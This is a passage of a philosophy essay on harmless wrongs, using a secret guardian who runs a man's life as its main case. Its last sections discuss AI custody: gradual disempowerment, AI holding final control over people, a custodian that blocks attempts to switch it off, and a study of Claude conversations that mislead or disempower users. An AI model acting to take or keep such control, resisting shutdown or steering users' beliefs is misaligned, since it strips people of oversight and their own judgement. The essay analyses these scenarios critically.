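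Ripstein later wrote about authority instead of sovereignty. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, quotes his claim about other people where your body and property are concerned: "Your decisions determine, rather than indicate, what they may do." A weather forecaster only indicates whether you should take an umbrella, so she can be wrong. But if you tell a guest that she may not use the spare room, you can't be wrong about whether she may, although you may be mean to refuse.

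Gardner asks what justifies this authority, since people often use it foolishly, for example by getting a giant squid tattooed over their whole face or putting a gambling-addicted cousin in charge of their children's money. He suggests that a system of private property, taken as a whole, leads to less waste and cruelty than the alternatives, much as democracy may be the least bad protection against misrule.

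This justification could fail if very competent guardians ran everybody's shops better than the owners could, because there would then be less waste without private authority. Gardner can partly answer this, because he also thinks it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than wisely. But Ben believes he is acting freely, and someone who thinks only feelings matter will ask what he is missing.

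In a passage quoted in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference* (Burri 2016), the philosopher Warren Quinn says that a person consists of his body and mind, so it is fitting that he should have the main say over what others do to them. To deny him this say would be to treat him as a cell in a larger organism. Quinn says explicitly that this justification doesn't depend on the arrangement making people better off.

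Burri adds that disregarding someone's status doesn't lower it. A murderer's victims were people whom nobody was permitted to kill, and the murder doesn't change that. So the visitor may have taken nothing from you. He acted as if you had no authority over your bed, but perhaps you have as much as you had before.

Quinn's argument works better for bodies than for property, because a person isn't made up of his shops or his bed. Ripstein extends the same kind of authority to both, but that authority doesn't obviously cover everything the guardian does to Ben. The letters and the firm belong to Ben, but his vote is neither part of his body nor his property, so his complaint about the ballot must rest on some other right, such as the right to an equal say in choosing a government.

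### A secret vaccination

In *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, Douglas (2025) describes a doctor who injects a man with a vaccine without his consent. The man doesn't notice, the vaccine works, it has no side effects, and the doctor has the best of motives. Douglas thinks the doctor has still infringed the man's right against interference with his body.

Someone might suspect that the nap slightly harmed the mattress or the owner's privacy. The vaccination example avoids this doubt because the man ends up healthier than he would have been. If he has a complaint, it is hard to trace it to anything that went badly for him.

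Douglas says that the doctor may have had sufficient justification. He follows the convention that infringing a right violates it only if the infringement is unjustified. In a deadly epidemic, with no time to explain, the doctor might be right to go ahead. But the man still seems to be owed something, at least an account of what happened. If the doctor could simply have asked, but didn't because the surgery was busy, his good motives wouldn't be much of an excuse.

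Douglas also tries to say what counts as trespassing on somebody's body. On his minimal account, trespass requires either touching the person or significantly altering his body by means that don't work through his mind, when he has neither waived nor forfeited his right. A woman who truthfully warns her neighbour about an escaped lion sharply raises his stress hormones, but her warning isn't a trespass because it works through his mind. She would be trespassing if she caused the same rise with a magnetic field. Waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver isn't a trespass either, because it alters the body too little.

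The guardian never touches Ben and affects him mainly through what Ben reads and hears. The guardian therefore commits no bodily trespass on the minimal account, and he could manage a person's whole life without committing one. Douglas isn't sure that this account is broad enough. He describes a host who plays the sound of frying onions to a sleeping guest, which makes her produce more saliva. She never notices the sound, and it has no other effect on her. It seems arbitrary to say that this is no trespass if using a magnet to make her salivate would be one.

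In *The Wrongness of Rape*, the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute (2000) use a much graver case, in which a man rapes a woman while she is unconscious and, for various stipulated reasons, it never comes to light. They argue that the rape does her no harm but is still a serious wrong, so the wrong can't consist in the harm that usually follows. Replying to a critic, Gardner says that victims' reactions play a derivative part in making rape wrong, which can still be a major one. Nagel similarly thinks that people are reasonably unhappy to discover a betrayal because it was already bad.

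Other writers doubt that the case is harmless. *Rethinking the wrong of rape* (2021) objects that the argument depends on an outdated conception of trauma. It says that Gardner and Shute confuse the judgements people make after an assault with the nervous system's response to a threat, which involves no deliberation. If a body can react to an event that the person can't remember, the woman might suffer without knowing why, and the harm would be experienced but unnoticed. Spena argues that on a more refined notion of harm, rape is never harmless. Wertheimer's *The harm and wrong of rape* (2010) also separates harm from wrong, and asks whether the harm is mainly a matter of experience.

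We could stipulate that the woman's body doesn't react either. People would then disagree about whether her life had gone worse, as they do about the betrayed man's. But they would readily say that she had been gravely wronged, without first needing a theory of well-being. Since the judgement that she was wronged is much firmer than the judgement about harm, it probably doesn't depend on whether she was harmed.

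### Trespass and negligence in the courts

Some parts of the law also allow a complaint without damage. In *John Dougherty v. William Stepp*, an 1835 case from North Carolina, the defendant had walked onto the plaintiff's unenclosed land with a surveyor and chain carriers and surveyed part of it, claiming it as his own. He hadn't marked any trees or cut any bushes. The trial judge held that this wasn't a trespass, and the jury found for the defendant. Chief Justice Ruffin reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. He wrote that the acts done on the land might affect the amount of damages, but "It is the entry that constitutes the trespass."

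Ruffin said that the law infers some damage from every unauthorised entry, even if it is only trodden grass, so he didn't quite say that a trespass can be harmless. But the inferred damage looks like a fiction, because the plaintiff would have won even if the surveyor had kept to bare rock. In another North Carolina case, *John B. Smith vs. John E. Fortiscue*, the court treated the trodden grass as a mere technical injury. It held that a landlord whose tenant occupied the land at will couldn't bring this kind of action over an entry that did no actual damage to the land.

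Ripstein's explanation fits the landlord's case quite well. If trespass is about who decides who comes in, a harmless entry wrongs the person in possession of the land, who isn't always the owner. If it were about damage to the grass, the landlord would seem to have as good a claim as anyone, since he owns it.

Negligence claims, by contrast, can fail if the claimant has not yet suffered a loss. Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, discuss Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose employer, a railway company, negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms when he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. The Supreme Court of Oregon likewise rejected a claim by a smoker who said that cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer, because she hadn't yet suffered an actual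 loss.

So the law gives a remedy to a landowner who has lost nothing but refuses one to a worker like Buckley, who may die. It would be odd to conclude that only the landowner was wronged. Adar and Perry argue that exposing someone to an unreasonable and foreseeable risk already wrongs him, whatever happens afterwards, and that courts should drop the requirement of harm. One American court conceded that "speeding is wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". The same court later denied that a pedestrian has a claim against every driver who might hit him. There may be good practical reasons for this, since courts could hardly hear all those claims.

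The trespass rule may also have practical reasons. Stepp claimed the land as his own, and an owner who lets a rival survey his fields without protest may find it harder to prove his title later. A trespass suit can settle who owns the land before anybody builds on it. The law is therefore only modest evidence that harmless wrongs exist. It also provides little evidence about wrongs that nobody notices, because people don't sue over trespasses they never learn about.

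### The secret listener

Covert surveillance is a more common example than the secret nap, because it needn't leave traces and the person doing it often has no wish to interfere. In an essay on privacy in The Point, Lowry Pressly discusses the retired judge in Krzysztof Kieslowski's film *Three Colors: Red*, who listens to nearly all his neighbours' telephone calls. He lives alone, records nothing and tells nobody. A young woman who finds out calls it disgusting, but decides not to tell one of the neighbours because the truth might break up his family.

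Her decision makes good sense if being wronged and being harmed are different things. She thinks the judge has already wronged the neighbour, and that telling the neighbour would add a lot of misery. Her decision doesn't show that he can't be wronged by something he doesn't know about, though people sometimes infer this. A doctor might also decide not to tell a dying woman that her brother had forged her signature years ago, without implying that the forgery was all right.

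Pressly wants to show that the listener also *harms* the person he listens to. He imagines a bored hacker on the other side of the world who watches a man's every keystroke, never uses what she learns, and never tells anyone. Suppose the man hides a shameful interest in graffiti from everyone he knows. Pressly argues that our selves depend partly on how others see us. Before the hacker looked, the man could still be, in everyone else's eyes, someone without that interest. He can no longer be that person to her, so Pressly thinks she has taken away some of his possibilities.

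This ingenious account of the harm doesn't explain the man's complaint. Suppose a librarian sees him reading a book about graffiti in a public reading room and draws the right conclusion. She has fixed him in her mind as the hacker has, so if that is a harm, she has done him the same harm. But he has no complaint against her, because she was doing her job and he chose to read in public. The difference seems to be that the hacker looked at something without his permission. Pressly at first denies that consent is the issue, but near the end he allows that being known may be connected with permission.

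He also mentions an interviewer who asked the journalist Glenn Greenwald for hard evidence that the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance had harmed any individuals. This is a reasonable question if the issue is how much compensation to pay. But it misses something if the people under surveillance are complaining that the agency read their messages. Someone whose neighbour reads her diary doesn't have to prove that she slept badly afterwards. (An agency that could read everyone's messages but never did would raise a separate question about power that is never used.)

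### Looking for an interest

These examples are awkward for anyone who thinks that our duties to other people exist to protect their interests. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, traces the difficulty to a claim that David Owens calls the injury hypothesis. It says that an act wrongs someone because it goes against one of her interests. Applied to the nap, the reasoning goes like this:

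1. An act wrongs a person only if it sets back one of her interests.
2. The secret nap sets back none of your interests.
3. So the secret nap doesn't wrong you.

Most people reject the conclusion, so they have to reject one of the premises.

*The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* keeps the first premise. It defends a theory on which every right rests on both the person's status as an equal and some aspect of her well-being, so every violation of a right sets back an interest. On this theory, people have a right against harmless trespass only if they have an interest in exclusive control of their property, beyond an interest in keeping it undamaged. The paper leaves open whether they have that further interest, and therefore whether they have the right. Feinberg was more confident, and counted his unseen trespasser's single step as a setback to the landowner's interest in exclusive possession.

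This saves the connection between wrongs and interests, but the harm is too small to match the complaint. If the nap sets back your interest in exclusive control, it does so for an hour, with no further consequences. A broken boiler would surely set back your interests more, yet you would have a much more serious complaint against the visitor than against anybody involved with the boiler. A defender of the paper could reply that a violation involves both a harm and a show of disrespect, and that the disrespect accounts for most of the complaint. This is plausible, but if disrespect explains nearly all of why the nap is wrong, it is less clear why there must also be a harm.

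Owens proposes, more unusually, that people have *normative* interests, meaning interests in what counts as a duty, a wrong and so on. One of these is an interest in being able to settle, by saying so, whether something wrongs them. On this view, it matters to you that others wrong you if they sleep in your bed without your agreement, and this interest is different from an interest in whether anybody actually sleeps there.

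On Owens's view, you have an interest in its being true that uninvited naps wrong you. The visitor's nap doesn't set back this interest, because the nap does wrong you. The interest therefore explains why you have the right, but it doesn't identify anything the visitor damaged. Healey points out that Owens himself rejects the injury hypothesis.

Healey doubts that there are such interests. Suppose Sally says that a man wrongs someone on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an interest in his not singing. This explains nothing, since nobody can see how the song could make that person's life worse. Similarly, Healey says, we need an independent reason to think that people's lives go better just because their society counts certain acts as wrongs. Healey also objects that, on Owens's view, a normative interest can make an act wrong only where there is a suitable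 social convention. Few people will believe that this is true even of rape, considered apart from the harm it causes, but Owens accepts that it is.

Healey prefers to give up the first premise. Interests can justify a general rule even if some breaches of it don't set back anyone's interests. Healey illustrates this with T. M. Scanlon's theory, on which an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Your interests in privacy and autonomy make it reasonable for you to reject a principle that lets strangers use your bed whenever they like. You are then entitled to expect people to stay out, and anyone who comes in wrongs you, even if that intrusion doesn't set back your interests.

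Students have an interest in fair marks, which is why examiners shouldn't look at the names on exam papers. If an examiner looks but gives the mark she would have given anyway, she hasn't harmed the student, but the student can still complain that she looked.

The will theory of rights, associated with H. L. A. Hart, gives interests a much smaller role. In this theory, to have a right is to control someone else's duty, so that you can insist on it or release him from it. Ripstein's later view is similar, because he describes rights over body and property as powers to forbid and permit. On this view, the nap wrongs you because you controlled whether the visitor was free to use your bed, and he used it without asking you to release him.

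The will theory has trouble explaining the rights of people who can't control anything. Nagel's contented patient can neither insist on a duty nor waive it, so a strict version of the theory implies that he has no rights, and that a nurse who secretly experimented on him in his sleep wouldn't violate any. Hardly anyone accepts this. Douglas assumes that a person who has lost the capacity for autonomy can still have a right against bodily interference. Burri says that newborn babies can be inviolable without being sovereign, which suggests that different complaints can have different grounds. Perhaps Ben has a complaint because the guardian bypassed his decisions, while the patient has one on some other ground, such as his status as a human being.

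### A rule with a secret exception

Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, say instead that we condemn harmless trespass because a rule permitting it would cause much harm that people would feel.

Edwards makes an argument of this kind about the criminal law. He compares a world that prohibits all trespass with one that prohibits only harmful trespass. In the more permissive world, more people would enter other people's homes, and some would find the owner in bed when they had thought he was on holiday. Homeowners would spend more on locks, and those who couldn't afford better locks would enjoy their homes less. So the harm principle can allow the state to punish the napper, even if his nap harmed nobody. Edwards adds that a careful trespasser usually takes some small risk of causing harm, and that even a tiny risk may be unjustified if the harm would be serious and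 there is little reason to take the risk.

Ripstein and Antony Duff object that the consequentialist account gives the wrong reason for punishing the napper. Hamish Stewart makes the same objection about rape. He says the account justifies the law by the harm that *other* people would suffer if rape were allowed, and that this fails to take the victim seriously.

We have to remove the chance of discovery to see how much the consequentialist argument depends on those other people. Edwards imagines a group who trespass harmlessly at night, when the owner can't detect them and stopping them wouldn't prevent any harm. He doubts that we may stop them if doing so would probably injure them and distress their families. He may be right, but this concerns what we may do to the trespassers. It could be wrong to punish them even though they had wronged the owner, just as it would be wrong to imprison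 somebody for reading his sister's diary.

A public rule allowing people to open letters whenever nobody could find out would cause a lot of anxiety, because nobody could be sure their own letters were safe. But a secret rule that allowed only the guardian to do this would cause no anxiety and no accidents, since we have assumed that he never slips. If felt harm is the only objection to opening letters, there is no objection to this rule.

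A consequentialist can answer that people shouldn't trust themselves to make secret exceptions. Most people who thought they could open letters harmlessly would be wrong, so the best rule forbids everyone to do it, and the guardian breaks that rule. This gives real people a strong reason not to act as he does. But on this account his mistake is presumption, like that of an expert driver who speeds on an empty road. It doesn't explain why Ben, rather than the public in general, should have the complaint.

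Healey's view may face a similar difficulty. Suppose a principle let only this guardian open Ben's letters, in secret and without any ill effects. If Ben's interest in privacy is an interest in avoiding the usual consequences of losing it, he seems to have no grounds for reasonably rejecting the principle. If he has an interest in privacy for its own sake, he can object, but then the guardian sets that interest back every time he opens a letter, and the wrong is no longer harmless. Healey could reply that principles for living together have to be general, and that people can't rely on them if each one comes with secret exceptions. But Ben already relies happily on the postal service, even though the guardian secretly opens his letters.

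The secret exception is not a problem for Ripstein's account. Ben hasn't given anyone permission to open his letters, and the guardian's skill at opening them doesn't change that. The account's weakness, which Gardner identified, is that it relies on people having this authority, and it is hard to say why they should have it. Still, every account of duties has to assume something, and the claim that other people may not open Ben's letters without asking him is at least as plausible as the claim that they may if they are skilful enough.

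### Four combinations

If harm and wrong are separate, there should be clear cases of each without the other. For each combination, the table gives one example that a hedonist could accept.

| | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wronged | An enemy secretly alters a candidate's exam script, and she fails and is miserable | A doctor secretly gives a man a safe and effective vaccine |
| Not wronged | A shout in the mountains starts an avalanche that nobody could have foreseen, and it injures a skier | A friend takes a nap in your spare room after you have told him he may |

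People with different theories of well-being will disagree about whether someone was harmed in some cases. A hedonist says that the guardian wronged Ben without harming him, while Feinberg says that the guardian did both. If a string of accidents had disrupted Ben's letters and votes in the same way, the hedonist would say that he was neither harmed nor wronged, and Feinberg that he was harmed but not wronged. In both versions, they disagree about whether Ben was harmed but can agree about whether he was wronged, because that depends on what people owe each other.

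A hedonist about well-being can therefore consistently accept that someone can be wronged without being harmed. To conclude that nobody can wrong Ben without affecting his feelings, she would need a further premise, such as the injury hypothesis or the view that well-being is all that matters morally. Many hedonists accept a premise like this, since hedonism and utilitarianism often go together, but hedonism doesn't require it.

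However, she can't accept Owens's explanation of harmless wrongs, which appeals to normative interests, because he thinks that people's lives go better when certain acts count as wrongs, whatever they feel. She can accept Ripstein's view or the will theory, since neither claims that authority over one's affairs makes one better off. She can then tell Ben's friends that they are right to be furious with the guardian on Ben's behalf, but she can't agree that Ben had a worse life.

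People care about being wronged even when it does them no harm. Someone who discovers that a colleague has been reading her emails for a year may find that nothing bad came of it and still want an apology. Her reaction helps answer some people's objection that Ben has little reason to care about having been wronged if the guardian did him no harm.

### Permission given, forgotten or never sought

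Whether an unnoticed act wrongs you can depend on something you said years before. Suppose you once told a friend that he could sleep at your flat whenever he was in town, and you have since forgotten. He comes in while you are at work, naps for an hour and leaves no trace. You notice nothing, as with Ripstein's visit, and the two men may have done exactly the same things in your flat. But your friend hasn't wronged you, because you gave him permission.

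Douglas describes valid consent as a way of waiving a right. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives the example of a boxer, who has no complaint when his opponent knocks him out in a legal match. Consent can be enough to waive a right even if the person had mixed feelings. Healey imagines a patient who freely agrees to an operation, knowing what it involves, and complains afterwards that he never really chose to have it. Healey thinks the patient is mistaken, because his agreement removed the surgeon's duty not to operate.

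So the guardian would have a good defence if Ben had agreed to all this at twenty, by signing a contract that asked the guardian to manage his affairs in secret and then taking a drug to forget it, like the users of Nozick's later experience machine. But permission to use someone's flat or open his post normally lasts only until he withdraws it, and Ben can't withdraw a permission he has forgotten giving. By fifty he may have a wife and employees, and want things he never thought of at twenty. If a right is a power to forbid and permit, the contract has left him with a power he doesn't know how to use. The guardian could reply that Ben used that power when he bound himself, as people do when they make promises. This may excuse the first few years of secret management, but it seems a weak defence of the next forty.

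More often, nobody has asked the patient. The secret vaccinator may say that his patient *would* have agreed, and he may well be right. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious woman after a car crash can't ask her, so what she would have wanted is the best guide available. But the vaccinator could have asked. On Ripstein's view, the patient's actual decision makes the injection permissible, so it isn't enough that he would have agreed.

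What someone would have said if asked still affects how serious the complaint is. If a man takes twenty pounds from a friend's wallet, knowing that she would gladly have lent it to him, she may be annoyed that he didn't ask. She would be much angrier if he had known that she would refuse. This counts against the guardian, since Ben would have been furious about the letters and would certainly have said no. Ben's failure to notice doesn't excuse the guardian either, because the guardian kept him from noticing precisely to avoid having to ask.

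Clara would have said yes because of how the guardian brought her up, which weakens his defence that he did only what she would have allowed. We wouldn't give much weight to a patient's agreement if the surgeon had spent years making sure that the patient never heard of any other treatment. The guardian could tell Clara what other people decide for themselves, let her try it for a few years, and then ask her. If she still wanted him to choose her work and her house, she would have little to complain about from then on, though she might still have a complaint about her childhood.

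## Living under an AI custodian without feeling the loss of control

Ben and Clara each live under one human guardian. Some people who study artificial intelligence expect AI systems to become similar guardians for everyone. In this arrangement, called AI custody, AI systems hold final control over human affairs and keep people safe and comfortable.

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from this remark. Sparrow thinks most people who worry about powerful AI ask how to make it kind, and he argues that being a pet would be bad even if the owner were kind.

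### Losing control gradually

Custody could begin with a sudden seizure of power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that nobody has to plan. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But they think it matters more that none of these systems can run without people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that needs human soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse.

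If AI systems did the work and the fighting, governments would lose these reasons to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can give less attention to their citizens. Using one system to repair another is also difficult. If a state taxed AI companies and gave everyone a generous income, people could live without wages, but they would then rely on a state that didn't need them.

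In the worst outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can't afford land or food. Their milder version, "relative disempowerment", is much closer to custody. People stay rich, or get richer, while their influence shrinks. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. The police can prevent most crimes and any uprising. Human culture might flourish too, as the art of many Indigenous peoples in North America does today, although those peoples have little influence over the states they live in.

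Such a change would be easy to miss because the usual signs of trouble would be absent. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may not appreciate how much protection they get from being needed by these systems, because nobody has ever lived without it. They therefore want researchers to track human influence directly, for instance by counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

They also hold that relative disempowerment in the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. This would be a loss to humanity as a whole, which could fall far short of what it might have achieved while each person's life went as well for them as before. It takes a further argument to show that any particular person is worse off without noticing it.

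Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, and they don't predict that people will stay comfortable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic about comfort. It argues that if companies soon build AI that can develop new technology without human help, people will probably lose control for good but survive, with no particular limit on their quality of life. Farm animals suffer because farmers use painful methods to get what they want from them. A sufficiently advanced AI would need nothing from people, so it would have no such reason to mistreat them, and keeping them comfortable would take a tiny share of its resources. It would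 only have to care a little, roughly as much as most people would care about saving a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so took few resources and carried no risk. The post suggests that training on human writing might produce that much concern.

One commenter replied that this balance is fragile, because people would die out if the AI cared slightly less, and it would share power with them if it cared slightly more. Another commenter mentioned billionaires, who could give you a few dollars without noticing the loss but don't. The author agrees that the argument fails unless AI cares at least a little about people, so the forecast depends on the guess that training will produce this concern.

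### Sparrow's argument that kindness isn't enough

Sparrow relies on the republicanism of the philosopher Philip Pettit, a theory of freedom that has nothing to do with the American party. On this theory, a person is unfree if someone dominates her, and domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, used or not. Sparrow's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
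2. Someone dominates people to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices they are in a position to make.
3. Power to interfere is arbitrary unless the people affected can effectively contest how it is used.
4. A superintelligent AI could interfere in human choices, and people couldn't effectively contest what it did.
5. So a superintelligent AI would dominate people, however kind it was.
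6. So people living under a kind superintelligent AI would not be free.

One might object to step 3 that power isn't arbitrary if its holder uses it only for people's good. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. People who can act as they like only while he allows it depend on his mood. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier wording of Pettit's definition that makes this clearer by describing a power to interfere "with impunity and at will".

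Perhaps the AI could ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow agrees that people can use AI as a tool in this way. But a government leaves its citizens free only if they can remove it when it stops listening, and nobody could remove a superintelligence that resisted. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about central banks. Legislators let a central bank act independently, but they can change its mandate and occasionally do. Republicans can propose to reform an institution that has too much power, but it is much harder to know what to reform if the power comes from being far more capable than everybody else. A law that let people overrule the AI would be worth little if they couldn't do so in practice.

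Step 4 fits a single superintelligence better than it fits the gradual scenario. Pettit defines domination as a power that *someone* has. If thousands of AI systems in banks, ministries and newsrooms gradually came to make most decisions, people might lose control just as completely, even though no single system could overrule them. A republican could count these systems together as one dominating power, or could accept that people can lose control of their affairs without having a master.

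The argument also ends with a conclusion about freedom, not well-being. A hedonist could accept all six steps and reply that unfree people may be no worse off. To show that custody harms people, Sparrow would have to add that being unfree makes a life worse even if it never affects how the life feels.

### Why people may not feel it

A power to interfere depends on what someone could do, so people can be subject to it without experiencing any effect. An agency that could read everyone's letters would have this power over people even if it never opened one. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book* gives Pettit's example of the American colonists, who had reason to revolt because the British crown could interfere with them, even though it didn't always do so. The colonists knew about the crown's power and resented it, but people living under an AI custodian might never find out about its power.

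Pettit's test for freedom in this sense is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear of intimidation or rebuke. As Sparrow points out, this shows whether people *feel* dominated. It shows whether they *are* dominated only if we assume that people usually have an accurate sense of where they stand with others.

That is a fair assumption about an employee and her boss, because she has probably seen him lose his temper. It fails for Ben, who can look anyone in the eye because he has never heard of the guardian. Clara knows about her guardian, but she would also pass the test because it has never occurred to her to fear him. An AI custodian could make the test even less reliable if people got most of their information about their position from the custodian.

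Some of Sparrow's other complaints also depend on people knowing that the AI controls them. He expects them to pander to it, as pets do to be fed, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react. Even if they weren't afraid, he says, they would know that they survived only because it let them. People under a hidden custodian wouldn't know this and would make plans without worrying about it, so the only objection left is that the custodian has power over them.

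### Whether unused power takes away freedom

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that a custodian's power to interfere matters in itself. They hold the pure negative view of freedom, which Moen describes as the view that a person is free to do something as long as no one prevents her. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that, for Carter and Kramer, how free she is overall depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. On this view, a bad-tempered master leaves his slave with little freedom because he is likely to interfere often. A custodian with a one-in-a-million chance of ever interfering would leave people almost as free as they would be without it.

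Pettit objects that this makes the slave's unfreedom depend on how likely the master is to interfere. According to Goldwater, Pettit holds that being unfree is part of being a slave, so a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree. This fits what many people think about slavery. The case of a custodian whom people would have chosen is less clear. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leaves him with a dilemma, and that one way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit someone's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. If Pettit conceded this, he would have to call Clara free.

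A low probability of interference doesn't guarantee freedom, however. No guard has to stop a prisoner who never tries his cell door, but the prisoner still isn't free to leave. Anyone who holds the pure negative view should therefore ask what *would* happen if people tried to do something, not just how often the custodian interferes. If the custodian would certainly block any attempt to switch it off, people aren't free to switch it off, even if nobody ever tries. They might still be entirely free to choose their jobs and friends.

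So the pure negative view and Pettit's can agree that people under a custodian like this have lost the freedom to get rid of it, but they disagree about whether those people are also unfree in matters where it doesn't interfere. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers whether the two views might reach the same judgements in practice, perhaps because power and prevention usually go together. An extremely powerful custodian that hardly ever interfered would be an unusual exception to that pattern.

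Niko Kolodny raises a different doubt, about whether merely being under someone's power gives a person a complaint. A large neighbour could easily break down your door, but few people would say his size gives you a complaint against him. Anyone who shares this doubt has to explain what is wrong with slavery under a kind master, and one answer is that the slave ranks below the master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) replies to a critic of this sort, who would replace the ideal of non-domination with one of non-subordination. Part of the ideal of non-subordination is having "no other individual as master".

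If rank is what matters, we need to ask whether an AI can rank above people. A volcano can destroy a village, but the villagers aren't its inferiors. An AI that ran the weather and took no interest in anybody might be more like the volcano, while one that granted some of people's requests and refused others would be much more like a master. Sparrow's comparison with pets suggests that he objects to low status as well as to unchecked power.

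### An AI that could never want to interfere

Sparrow considers an AI that comes into existence wanting to serve people and never wants to change. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. But he thinks people would still be subject to the AI's whims as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to *want* to act against their interests.

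This asks more of AI than we ask of other people. A loving mother could poison her children's lunch, though she may be incapable of wanting to. Most of us would not see this as a threat to the children's freedom, though a republican could point out that the law and the neighbours also protect them. People would have no such protection from a superintelligence.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that it would be a genuine agent if its desires were fixed this way. He also points out that fixing its motives could be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

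This last worry may be more serious than he allows. The design would rule out malice but not mistakes. Suppose the AI sincerely concludes that people are better off living in small towns, and begins closing the cities. It is acting in their interests as it understands them, but they disagree and can't stop it. Pettit's test, as Sparrow quotes it, is whether power has to track people's interests "according to their own judgements". An AI that could never want to hurt anyone might fail that test. It would pass only if its design also made it yield when people disagreed, which would make it a servant rather than a custodian.

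### The case for comfortable custody

Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he would still call this a threat and not a promise. The best case for custody takes up this concession:

1. To judge whether custody is good for people, we should compare it with the lives they would otherwise be likely to have.
2. Under a kind custodian, people would be safe, healthy and content.
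3. Without a custodian, they would be at serious risk of war, poverty or tyranny.
4. Losing final control, if they never felt the loss, would be less bad for them than facing those risks.
5. So people would be better off under a kind custodian.

History supports the third step. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that societies run by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, and most of the victims had no control over these events. An ordinary voter has very little influence over her government and hardly any over the world economy, so it isn't obvious that she would lose much if AI systems took over both.

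A custodian could also protect people from each other. Sparrow remarks that many women and many employees know what it is like to live with someone who can interfere with them at whim. If a custodian stopped every violent husband and bullying manager, it would replace millions of nearby masters with a distant one. A republican who cares about how much domination people live under would have to compare the two situations before rejecting the custodian.

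The custodian wouldn't have to make everyone's decisions, either. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that people obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce them. In the same way, a superintelligence might arrange the world while leaving people's choices and their consequences to them. It might even leave some problems unsolved so that people still had something worth doing. But a custodian, unlike the laws of physics, would have plans and respond to what people did, so it could coerce them if it wanted to.

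The comparison in the third step is also open to doubt, because people may have other alternatives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts comfortable custody but doesn't recommend it. It favors pausing the development of such AI, for a thousand years if necessary, over letting it permanently take nearly everything humanity might one day have. If a pause was possible, the custodian's builders can't defend building it just by pointing to the disasters it prevents, particularly if racing to build it made those disasters more likely.

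Someone who thinks control is good in itself can still accept the fourth step if she thinks safety is worth more. The step is easiest to accept if the custodian governs only large matters, such as war and disease, and lets people run their own shops and write their own letters, and hardest if it does to everyone what the guardian did to Ben. In either case, the argument shows at most that people are better off. They could still have been wronged, like the man who received a useful vaccine without being asked.

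### What people notice today

People already hand some of their decisions to AI, and often seem to like the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain wrote it as Anthropic researchers, and two of their co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

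The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They mostly measured the *potential* for this, because conversations seldom reveal what someone values. AI models screened the conversations and rated this potential from none to severe. In a check, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

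Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with below 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked the AI to write their romantic messages in full and sent what it wrote.

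Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the damage had happened. Users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some who had sent messages drafted by the AI regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people may regret something without returning to tell the AI, or may never realise that anything went wrong.

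Sharma and colleagues checked whether users minded by looking at a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that people who didn't know they had been misled were quite satisfied. The share was much smaller when users had acted against their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

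These ratings can't establish that people prefer to give up their judgement. Users chose which conversations to rate, they rated each one as a whole, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The study doesn't show custody either, because Claude's users could close the window or ask a friend and the AI couldn't stop them. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. Their definition would apply to Ben, who is wrong about who runs his shops, but it might not apply to Clara, who knows who makes her decisions and doesn't object.

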